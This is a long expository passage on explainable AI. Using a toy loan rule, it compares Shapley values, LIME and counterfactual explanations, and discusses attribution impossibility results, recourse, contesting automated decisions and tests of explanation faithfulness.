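A linear surrogate fitted to all four cases with equal weight gives slopes of 25 for a job and 15 for savings. These match the Shapley values computed with the applicant who has both as the baseline. The two methods always match when there are two yes-or-no features, but generally not when there are more. Leaving out the applicant who has both, because they differ from this case in both facts, lowers the slopes to 15 and 5. LIME's weights usually give slopes between these two results. For example, if a case that differs in one fact counts a quarter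 as much as the original, and a case that differs in both counts a sixteenth as much, the slopes are 19 and 9.

| What someone might ask | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| How does the 40-point gap to an applicant with both divide up? | 25 | 15 |
| How does the 15-point gap to the sister divide up? | 15 | 0 |
| How does the 15-point gap to the average applicant divide up? | 10 | 5 |
| Which straight-line rule best fits all four cases? | 25 | 15 |
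| Which straight-line rule fits the three cases nearest the applicant? | 15 | 5 |

Every row is correct, but a row can mislead readers who take it as the answer to a different question, whether or not that question is in the table. For example, the line fitted to all four cases starts at 45 points, so it predicts 70 for an applicant with only a job, which is just enough for the loan. Under the real rule, that applicant scores 65 and does not get the loan.

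The weights also depend on which output is being explained. All of these figures explain the score. If the output is instead the decision, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0, the Shapley calculation against the applicant who has both assigns exactly half of the difference to each missing item, so the job is no longer the bigger factor. A comparison with the sister leaves no difference to divide, because the lender refused her too.

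### Baselines, correlated features and impossible people

The loan rule has only four possible cases, so one can list every baseline. Real models have far too many cases for that, and the software usually comes with a default baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) mentions all zeros, the population average, random people from the training data and, for pictures, a blurred copy. The default can hide a feature's influence. For example, Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case and adds up the slope for each feature along the way. It then multiplies each total by the feature's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is all black, a black pixel in a scan is at distance zero and gets no weight, however much the model relies on it.

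Correlated features cause a different difficulty. Suppose the lender's file also records whether the applicant receives a monthly salary, which is true of everyone with a steady job and nobody else, but the rule doesn't use this entry. Computing a Shapley value requires filling in values for features treated as missing, and there are two common ways to do this. One is to draw the values at random, regardless of the applicant's known features. Measured against the average applicant, this gives 10 for the job, 5 for savings and, as one would hope, 0 for the salary record. But it requires scoring impossible applicants, who have no job and draw a salary. The other way is to use only values consistent with the known features. This avoids impossible applicants, but it gives about 5.4 each for the job and the salary record and 4.2 for savings, so the salary record, which the rule ignores, outweighs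 savings, which it uses.

How often such impossible people appear depends on the data. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, took 250 people from a US census dataset and made 5,000 altered copies of each by adding random noise to five numerical features. About 73 percent of the copies broke a physical constraint, mostly by having negative capital gains or losses. If someone has zero of both, noise makes each one negative half the time, so three copies in four have at least one negative figure. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. With LIME's own sampling on a different set of six features, without capital gains or losses, only 0.2 percent of the copies were impossible.

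The explanation of a decision about a real person can depend on the model's outputs for people who could not exist. The training data contained no such people, so training did not correct the model's outputs for them.

Burger also measured how closely surrogates match the model they approximate. In a simple artificial problem, Burger picked 50 points where a neural network gave two classes almost equal probability, and fitted a surrogate around each. The average squared error was about twice as large close to the point as over the whole neighbourhood. At the point itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average, so where the network gave 50 percent, the surrogate might give 31 or 69. The overall score did not reveal this because only 4 percent of the test cases lay close to the point. These surrogates weighted all their samples equally. LIME's weighting is meant to reduce this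 error, but a tighter weighting leaves fewer samples that count.

The samples are also random, so a second run can give a different answer. Burger used LIME's fitting procedure to explain a fixed model's output for 250 people, then redrew the samples from the same pool. The top-ranked feature changed in 8 percent of cases. When Burger shuffled the sampled values so that features no longer occurred together as they do in real records, the top-ranked feature changed in 16 to 20 percent of cases. The surrogates' fit to the model hardly changed in either test, so a good fit does not single out one set of weights.

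More samples can reduce this kind of variation, but they don't help when the model itself changes. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that if two correlated features are interchangeable in training, no ranking can reflect the particular model, stay the same after retraining, and still put one feature above the other. In their example of a credit model that uses both income and debt-to-income ratio, retraining on the same data from a different random starting point can swap the two at the top of the list. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions over 25 or more retrained models and reporting any ties.

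The theorem concerns rankings of overall importance, averaged over many cases, and the remedy suits those rankings better than it suits a refusal letter. The average over 25 models describes what the data supports, but it may not be true of the one model used to refuse the applicant.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 routinely applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They worried when methods disagreed about which features came top, in what order, or in which direction they pushed the prediction, but they did not expect the raw numbers to match. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial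 or against it.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures of disagreement and used them to compare six methods on tables, text and images. One test used a neural network that predicted the risk level COMPAS, a US tool for forecasting reoffending, gave to criminal defendants. Of the 15 possible pairs of methods, 10 ranked the seven features in broadly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on news text, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored the same ready-made regions (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two slope-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

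Some of this conflict arises because the methods measure different things, as the rows of the loan table do. On the tabular data, the methods that report only the slope at a point agreed with each other, and so did those that multiply the slope by the feature's size or its distance from a baseline, but the two groups disagreed. The data scientists, however, were using all of them to determine which features mattered.

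The team then showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. When participants saw a conflict and had to choose which explanation to rely on, they picked Kernel SHAP in 67 percent of its match-ups and one of the slope-based methods in only 7 percent. Their reasons often had little to do with the particular case. About a third cited the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third preferred the explanation that fitted their intuition, which favors plausible explanations over faithful ones.

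Krishna and colleagues report that 86 percent of responses about everyday practice described personal rules of thumb or not knowing what to do. The figure comes from the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements between explanations at work. Seven had a favourite method or a similar heuristic, five had no way of deciding, and two tried to measure which explanation matched the model better. The group is small, so the exact percentage means little, but it is still notable that only two mentioned checking.

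*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more. This would spare practitioners from having to choose between conflicting explanations. But agreement wouldn't show that the explanation is right, since two methods that share a bad baseline can agree perfectly.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attribution is not a safe guide to what would happen if a feature changed. A large positive number for income does not guarantee that more income would raise the score, and a zero does not guarantee that the feature makes no difference. People often make both inferences. The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival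 results.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output, which is the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, in a model whose features do not interact, each feature gets the number it would get on its own.

A small example shows how these virtues cause the trouble. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and the baseline is someone who earns £20,000. Two models that use only income both score the applicant 60 and the baseline 50, so completeness requires the attribution for income to be +10 in both. But the score keeps rising with income in one model, while in the other it peaks at £28,000 and is falling at £30,000, so a small raise would lower the applicant's score. Someone who sees only the "+10" cannot tell which model produced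 it. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because it lets us isolate the contribution of income and apply completeness to that alone.

The argument also depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the set of models the user cannot rule out must include models that combine any behaviour near the case with simple bends further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. The loan rule doesn't, since it is a single known formula with two yes-or-no inputs.

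Under these assumptions, consider any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two ways the model might behave near the case, such as rising or falling with income. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the test by its specificity (how reliably it recognises the first behaviour) and its sensitivity (how reliably it recognises the second), each taken over the worst model in the set. They proved that

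specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, with one half on each side, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than a guess.

The team also tested whether attributions work better on real networks than in the worst case. They trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. For anyone using such networks, these results are stronger evidence than the theorem alone, though the experiments covered only two tasks and fairly small models.

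Some methods remain reliable despite the theorem. Attributions recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and for any model the slope at a point gives the right answer for a sufficiently small change in a feature. One can also always change the input and run the model again. For a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect from a group of ten features more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. This takes more computation than one attribution, but it answers the question directly. Explanations based on what would have changed the decision take the same approach.

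### Narrower questions and sets of answers

Sarpong and Commey defend attribution methods by pointing out that they compute exactly what their definitions specify, and that many of their failures begin with an unstated choice. In their view, the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually badly posed until someone specifies the baseline, the treatment of missing features and the other choices involved. They propose a ten-item checklist of such choices for researchers to report.

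This defence works completely for the loan rule, where "Against an applicant with both, the job accounts for 25 of the 40 points, with joint points shared equally" is true and unambiguous. It helps less with the theorem, because stating the baseline of £20,000 in full does not show the applicant whether a raise would help. A well-specified attribution can therefore still fail to answer the applicant's question. The defence also helps less with letters to consumers, because few readers would know how to interpret a baseline and because the lender chooses it.

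Even a well-chosen question may have no short answer in a large model. Ulrike von Luxburg made this point in a talk that Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, describes on a statistics blog. Shapley values describe a model exactly if its features simply add up, but such models need the least explaining. Covering interactions requires extra numbers for pairs of features, then triples, and so on. The loan rule needs just one extra number, because losing the job alone removes 35 points, losing the savings alone removes 25, and 20 of those points are counted in both figures. A network with thousands of interacting inputs would need more numbers than anyone could read, and ordinary Shapley values reduce them to one average per feature.

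Other researchers want to change how SHAP scores are defined. *The Explanation Game* (2025) draws on examples in which exact SHAP scores mislead about which features are relevant, so better approximation would not help. The correction surveyed in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* keeps Shapley's averaging but bases v(T) on logic, roughly on whether the facts in T are enough to guarantee the output. For the refused applicant, lacking a job guarantees refusal and so does lacking savings, so the two would get equal weight. This answers a clear question about the decision, but it no longer shows that a job carries more points than savings.

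Another option is to give each applicant a set of attributions instead of just one. Fokkema and co-authors (2023) proved that no method producing one attribution per case can in general be both robust, meaning that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical weights, and sensitive to recourse, meaning that the weights point towards a change that would help. For example, one applicant might do best to raise their income while an almost identical applicant would do best to reduce their debt, and the weights cannot shift gradually from one piece of advice to the other. A set of attributions can show both applicants both routes.

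In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four factors and trained five kinds of model to predict them. All five had low error, but SHAP gave the factors moderately different importances in each. Recent credit inquiries ranked first and length of credit history second in all five, but the order of missed payments and credit utilisation was reversed in two. Li therefore keeps a set of explanations that work about equally well. One language model writes explanations in ordinary sentences, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions when the predictions are wrong. Combining the explanations improved predictions of which customers would leave a company and how long patients would survive.

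Sentences can also express conditions that a list of weights cannot, such as "savings help much more if you have a job". But Li counts an explanation as faithful if it captures the true relationships in the data, regardless of how a particular model uses them. If the lender's model had learned to penalise something that has no bearing on repayment, explanations chosen this way could leave that out, even if it was the reason for the refusal.

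## Explaining a decision by what would have changed it

A counterfactual explanation states the result of changing some facts in an application and running the model again. Wachter and colleagues define it as a statement of the values that led to the applicant's score and other values that would have led to a different score, with everything else held constant. Any refusal has many such explanations, since someone who would have got the loan with £45,000 would presumably also have got it with £60,000. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the nearest case with a different outcome, the one that changes the applicant's facts as little as possible.

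### Searching for the nearest case

To find a counterfactual, the software keeps a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the facts of the case instead. It looks for the altered case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real case, f is the model, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures the distance between two cases. The first term grows as the altered case misses the wanted output, and the second grows as it moves away from the real case. The software solves for x′, increases λ so that missing the output costs more, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

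The answer depends heavily on the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much people typically differ on that feature (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results. This tends to produce cases that differ from the original in only a few features, which keeps the explanations short.

They tested several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28 had a below-average prediction. Under an unscaled distance, the nearest case with an average prediction was a white student with a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9, although American grade averages normally stop at about 4. Under the scaled distance, it was a white student with the same grade average of 3.3 and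 an exam score of 33.5. The first version of the search gave some students a race of −0.3 or 0.9, so the researchers restricted race to its two actual values.

Scaling by the spread of the data does not make the choice neutral. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that one lender's data might equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure measures how hard the person would find either change. A lender could tailor its advice by learning about applicants' health, family and plans, but that would invade their privacy.

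Even so, the method keeps explanations short. The law-school network has 941 weights, but the explanation for that student uses only an exam score and a race. The reader does not have to understand the model, and the lender does not have to publish it. The EU Court's suggestion about variations in a customer's data has the same advantage. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that nearly all existing methods produce only one of several possible families of explanations.

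### The loan example at three thresholds

Lawyers often test whether a fact caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have happened "but for" that fact. At the usual threshold of 70, neither the applicant's lack of a job nor their lack of savings passes this test alone, because adding only a job would bring the score to 65 and adding only savings would bring it to 55.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) avoids this problem by testing sets of features. A set explains a decision if changing all of its features changes the decision but changing only some of them does not. With the threshold at 70, the only such set is the job and the savings together. If the lender lowered the threshold to 55, changing either one would be enough, so there would be two explanations.

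| Threshold | Smallest change that brings approval | Attribution of the 40-point gap to an applicant with both | Attribution of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | a job, or savings | job 25, savings 15 | half each |
| 60 | a job | job 25, savings 15 | all to the job |
| 70 | a job and savings | job 25, savings 15 | half each |

The attribution of the score is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Attributing the decision gives a different result for the middle row, but the other two rows still get the same result as each other, even though the applicant needs opposite advice in them. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show the same thing with two abstract rules. They also construct a rule in which the feature with the largest weight never affects the decision, because it only raises scores that have already passed the threshold.

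At 55, the lender has to choose what to mention. A bank that sells savings accounts might truthfully tell the applicant that savings would have secured the loan, but leave out the job. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar choice over interest rates. Someone who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not realise that a different change would have qualified them for a cheap one. Listing every option would remove the lender's discretion, but a long enough list would also reveal the model.

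### When following the advice does not work

Some changes are impossible. A man with a high predicted risk of a heart attack gains little from learning that the system would not have warned him if he were a woman. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore assign a penalty to changing each feature and search first for the changes that move the score most per unit of penalty. An infinite penalty rules out changing sex. Excluding such changes gives better advice, but Barocas and colleagues warn that it can hide the fact that a decision depended on race and lead people to think the outcome was within their control.

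Other changes are possible but have side effects. Suppose a lender's letter tells an applicant to earn more, and they move to a better-paid job. If the model also rewards years with the same employer, the move may hurt their application as much as the raise helps it. The letter was right about the effect of income if nothing else changed, but changing jobs also reset the applicant's length of employment, which they may not have known counted.

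An applicant can also raise the score without becoming more likely to repay. Someone could borrow money from a relative for the week of the application, so that the lender records savings. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the person's real situation changes. They propose recommending only actions that lead to improvement. That requires knowing what causes people to repay, which is much harder than finding out what raises the score.

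Bad advice of this kind can also stop working once people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical employer whose model favours programmers with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Rejected applicants learn that more activity would help, and some install tools that generate it automatically. By the time the employer retrains the model, activity no longer predicts skill, so the new model ignores it and rejects these applicants again.

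The team simulated this with data on college admissions. Among applicants who had followed standard counterfactual advice, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 percent once the model was retrained. It did not fall among those whose advice was limited to real improvements. The researchers had deliberately made the superficial change easier, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

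Even a real qualification can become a worse predictor of suitability when rejected applicants acquire it. König and colleagues constructed an example in which 55 percent of applicants with a degree are suitable, and the employer accepts any group in which more than half are suitable. Everyone the employer rejects then gets a degree, but only about 18 percent of them become suitable. If these applicants make up a fifth of the new training data, the suitable share among all degree holders drops to about 43 percent, and the retrained model rejects all degree holders.

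Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the old model for people who have received advice, or promising them the loan if they meet the stated terms within a certain period. This would protect someone who spent a year building up savings, but it would also oblige the lender to accept someone who met the savings requirement by borrowing the money for a week. Lenders would therefore have good reason to limit such promises to changes that make repayment more likely.

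### Contesting the decision instead

Someone who thinks the refusal was wrong needs different information. Huang and Grote distinguish between information that provides enough evidence to trigger a review and information that provides enough to overturn the decision. They adopt the first, less demanding standard.

A counterfactual can support a complaint of discrimination. In an example from Huang and Grote, a job applicant called Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, which is the nearest counterfactual, but he would also have been hired if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even though it is not the nearest. A method designed for recourse would never mention it, because Kenji cannot change his race. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that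 race was irrelevant.

Testing one characteristic at a time is not enough either. A model might still reject a woman of colour if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. This has the same structure as the loan rule at 70. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with a caseworker to help choose them. They discuss Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. Behm might not have connected the rejections to the tests, but a caseworker who knew his history could have suggested asking whether a different test result would have changed the decision. The number of questions is limited because someone who asks enough of them can reconstruct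 the model or infer private information from it.

### Why an error nearby is not enough

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask the harder question of what should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. They take the lender's aims as given. If it wants to lend to people who will repay, a decision is normatively correct when it matches what the applicant would in fact do. Nobody knows that in advance, so the lender sets a threshold for the probability of repayment. A decision is epistemically correct when it matches the true probability for people with the applicant's features. In symbols, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

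- **Normatively correct decision:** Y, which is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not
- **Epistemically correct decision:** 1 if P(Y = 1 | x) > τ, otherwise 0
- **Actual decision:** 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

Here x stands for the applicant's true features, x̃ for the features on file, p̂ for the model's estimate and τ for the threshold. Suppose τ is 90 percent and people like the applicant repay 80 percent of the time. Refusing is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect if this applicant would have repaid.

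Freiesleben and colleagues show that a conflict between an explanation and common sense is weaker evidence of a wrong decision than people often hope, even when common sense is right.

A counterfactual might show that a lender refused someone earning £30,000 but would have approved them at £30,100. If people this similar should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. In the paper's numerical example, the true probability of repayment equals a single feature x, the correct threshold for approval is 0.5, and a faulty model approves everyone above 0.25 and up to 0.75. The model refuses a person at 0.2 and approves a similar person at 0.26, when it should have refused both.

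LIME, which fits a straight line to the model's behaviour near the case, can show that a feature pushes the estimate in the wrong direction. The same faulty model gives a person at 0.6 an estimate of 0.8, and its estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. These estimates are wrong, but 0.6 and 0.8 are both above the threshold, so the model is right to approve this person and makes the correct decision for everyone within 0.1 of them.

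An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision in similar cases. In the loan rule at 70, "no savings" is a perfect anchor for refusal. Suppose everybody agrees that a steady job should be enough to get a loan. The anchor then shows that the lender wronged the applicant's sister, who has a job but no savings, but not that it wronged the applicant, who has no job. If the applicant did have a job, the agreed principle would prove the refusal wrong even without the anchor.

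In each case the conflict shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the person, and most models make errors somewhere. That might still justify a review under Huang and Grote's lower standard. The argument also does not affect Kenji's complaint, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set ethical objections aside. If an employer may not use race, a person has grounds to complain that race changed the outcome, however accurate the prediction was.

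### Three stronger grounds for reversal

The definitions suggest other things to check: whether the model's estimate p̂ is reliable for this person, whether the recorded features x̃ are correct, and whether the features leave out something important.

**Equally good models that disagree.** Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender had learned its rule from past loans and trained 100 versions. If 60 refuse the sister and 40 approve her, at least 40 must be wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance that a model trained this way gets a person's case wrong is at least the smaller of the two shares. They want lenders to tell applicants how much such models disagree about their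 cases.

A lender could reply that the theorem is about a model drawn at random and does not show which side is right. If refusal is correct, the sister's refusal was correct no matter how many models disagree. Splits are also likely for applicants near the threshold, and approving them all would amount to lowering it. A 60–40 split therefore seems a very good reason to have a person examine the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically.

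The recorded facts may be wrong. Suppose the sister has savings at another bank that the lender's file omits. With the file corrected, she scores 90 instead of 65 and gets the loan. The lender can hardly reject this result without casting doubt on its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose showing people the data used about them and letting them run the model on corrected values.

Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals help people find such mistakes by pointing to the data that mattered. Huang and Grote answer that this depends on luck. A mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio will notice the error only if the explanation happens to mention that ratio, so it is simpler to show her the record. The lender would probably object to the queries, since four of them would reveal every score the loan rule can give. An error in the record is also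 a narrow ground for challenging a refusal. If the applicant without a job had savings that the file wrongly omitted, correcting the file would raise the score only to 55, and the refusal would stand.

A model with a fixed list of inputs can't consider other evidence, such as the handwritten notes or essay version history that a professor would consider if software flagged a student for cheating. Evidence is overruling, in the paper's terms, if taking it into account would move the person across the decision threshold. Huang and Grote's example of a vegan man with a high predicted risk of chronic fatigue fits this description. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much. If he learns that the prediction depended on his diet, he knows which assumption to rebut, though the prediction could still be right.

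In support, Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that perfectly estimated probabilities lead to no more wrong decisions, on average, when they take more features into account. If every mistake counts the same, this holds in general only for a threshold of 50 percent. Suppose a lender has a threshold of 90 percent and 100 applicants, 94 of whom would repay. The lender cannot tell them apart, so it approves them all and makes 6 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 50 who are certain to repay and 50 who each have an 88 percent chance of repaying. The lender refuses the second group and makes 44 mistakes, because 44 of them would have repaid. This is still an improvement by the lender's own standard, because a 90 percent threshold implies that one default is as bad as nine lost customers.

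A more practical objection is that applicants will submit only the evidence that helps them, while the proof assumes that the lender sees the evidence whether or not it helps. If lenders took every favourable document at face value, they would approve too many applications, mostly to the benefit of people with the time and confidence to argue. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that lenders usually have no model for weighing arbitrary new evidence, and expect the two sides to negotiate. Lenders would then need staff to hear applicants out, which is part of the cost that automation was supposed to save.

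## How explanations are tested for accuracy and for usefulness

Staff who listen to an applicant's case usually start from an explanation that software produced. That explanation may be wrong about the model, or it may be accurate but not help anyone make a better decision. Researchers test for these two problems separately, and an explanation can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

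Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing an explanation's plausibility to readers with its faithfulness to the model, because an explanation can have either without the other. If a developer trains a second program on explanations written by people, then uses it to explain the model's outputs, its explanations will probably sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they describe what the model did. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. The newsgroup classifier shows the reverse, because LIME found that it counted the word "Posting" towards atheism, which is an absurd reason but was true of that program.

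Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind, for example when a judge relies on it to interpret a forecast that a defendant will reoffend. They want researchers to stop asking people to rate faithfulness, because people can only judge whether an explanation fits their expectations, and if they already understood the model they wouldn't need an explanation. Comparing the explanation with an expert's reasons doesn't work either, because a model can reach its answer, right or wrong, in a way no expert would.

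Researchers have no obvious standard to compare an explanation with, because nobody has a list of the true reasons behind a trained network's output. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a set of bird photographs in which some species appear only in front of trees. A model might recognise those species by the trees, and an explanation that outlined the bird would then be wrong. Researchers therefore have to use indirect tests, whose results vary between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

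### Removing features and keeping them

The simplest check is to remove the features that an explanation picks out and run the model again. If they mattered, the output should change. One can also do the opposite, keeping only those features and checking that the output stays the same. The usual measures are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

where x is the case, R is the set of features the explanation picks out, and s is the model's score for the output it originally gave. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low figure for sufficiency. Suppose a program is 90 percent sure that a film review is negative, and the explanation picks out the word "dull". If the program is only 40 percent sure without that word, comprehensiveness is 50 points. If it is 85 percent sure when it sees nothing else, sufficiency is 5.

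To test an attribution, which ranks every feature, researchers delete the features one at a time, starting from the top, and plot the score. If the attribution is accurate, the score should fall faster than it would if the features were deleted in random order. Sarpong and Commey consider it an advantage that this test needs no human opinion about the right answer.

Deletion misses a reason when another reason is enough to produce the same decision. If the review also contains "boring", removing "dull" may not change the result, even though the program used both words. Similarly, the refused loan applicant would still be refused after gaining only a job or only savings.

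Another weakness is that removing a feature usually means putting something else in its place. Setting a loan applicant's income to zero, for example, makes the applicant look much worse. Tests on pictures usually cover patches with black, grey or a blur, but the training data may not have included such pictures, so the model's score may drop simply because they look strange. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared several fillers and found that those that removed information most effectively also produced the least realistic pictures. Retraining the model on the altered pictures would make them familiar, but the test would then apply to a new model.

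Keeping only the chosen features has similar problems, because the test starts from a picture that is almost entirely filler. According to *Back to the Baseline*, this favours whichever method gets the model back to a normal-looking picture in the fewest steps. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a more serious failure. The researchers adjusted explanations to get the best possible score on this test, then disabled the internal features that had supported the network's answer on the original picture, and the score stayed high. The chosen pixels were enough to produce the answer, but the network could do so using different internal features from those it had relied on originally.

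### Known rules and scrambled weights

When nobody knows the right explanation for a real model, researchers can build a test case where the right explanation is known. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds were unrelated to the label, so an explanation that highlighted them was wrong.

This works only if the trained model actually uses the shapes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticizes many such tests for tabular data because they define the correct explanation from the way the data was made, without looking at the model. High accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the expected features, since two equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by using handwritten models, whose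 behaviour is known exactly. However, a method may explain small handwritten models well and still fail on a large trained network. Even when the rule is known, there may be several correct attributions, as with the loan rule.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) described a well-known but less demanding test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network, and reasoned that a map should change if what the network has learned is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps.

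Maps of plain slopes and maps from a method called Grad-CAM changed a good deal when the researchers randomized the network's weights. Maps from guided backpropagation, which traces slopes back through the network and discards the negative ones, hardly changed even when every weight was random. With Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, although the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative had lost all relation to the original almost immediately.

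Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The researchers compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any network. The two looked very similar, which explains why people found the maps convincing, since the outline of a bird is a plausible reason for the label "bird".

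Later work weakened the case against particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. When a picture contains a single object, even a scrambled network's map tends to trace it, so the result depends partly on the pictures. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can change with the network's weights and still misrepresent them.

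### Why the tests disagree

Different tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight published criteria in a common form to find out why. Each criterion specifies which altered cases to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They found that the criteria test different claims. An explanation that lists "no steady job" could mean that the output depended on the missing job, that the missing job was enough to produce the output, or that it accounts for a certain number of points. The loan rule gives a different verdict on each:

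| Claim about the missing job | What to change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal depended on it | Give the applicant a job | False: 65 points, still refused |
| It was enough for a refusal | Give the applicant savings but no job | True: 55 points, still refused |
| It accounts for 25 points | Add a job, with or without savings | True only on average: the score rises by 35 or 15 |

Even researchers who agree on the claim can disagree about the comparisons. One of the eight criteria, called infidelity, uses an attribution to predict how the score will change and averages the squared errors:

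infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

In the loan example, one attribution gives 25 to the job and 15 to savings, and another gives 15 and 5. If the researcher adds only one item at a time to the refused applicant's file, the second attribution is perfect, with an infidelity of 0, and the first has an infidelity of 100. If the researcher also tries adding both items, and counts all three changes equally, the first attribution's infidelity falls to 67 and the second's rises to 133. The ranking reverses even though the rule and the criterion are the same.

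Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring faithfulness is not enough. A faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but someone still has to decide what the explanation claims. They think the setting can sometimes determine this, and they apply the idea to a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in US refusal letters. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant and an approved reference applicant, then lists the largest contributions. Since a letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, Shanklin and colleagues want the reference to be someone who only just qualified. The bank's researchers allowed for that choice, but their illustration used a very strong applicant.

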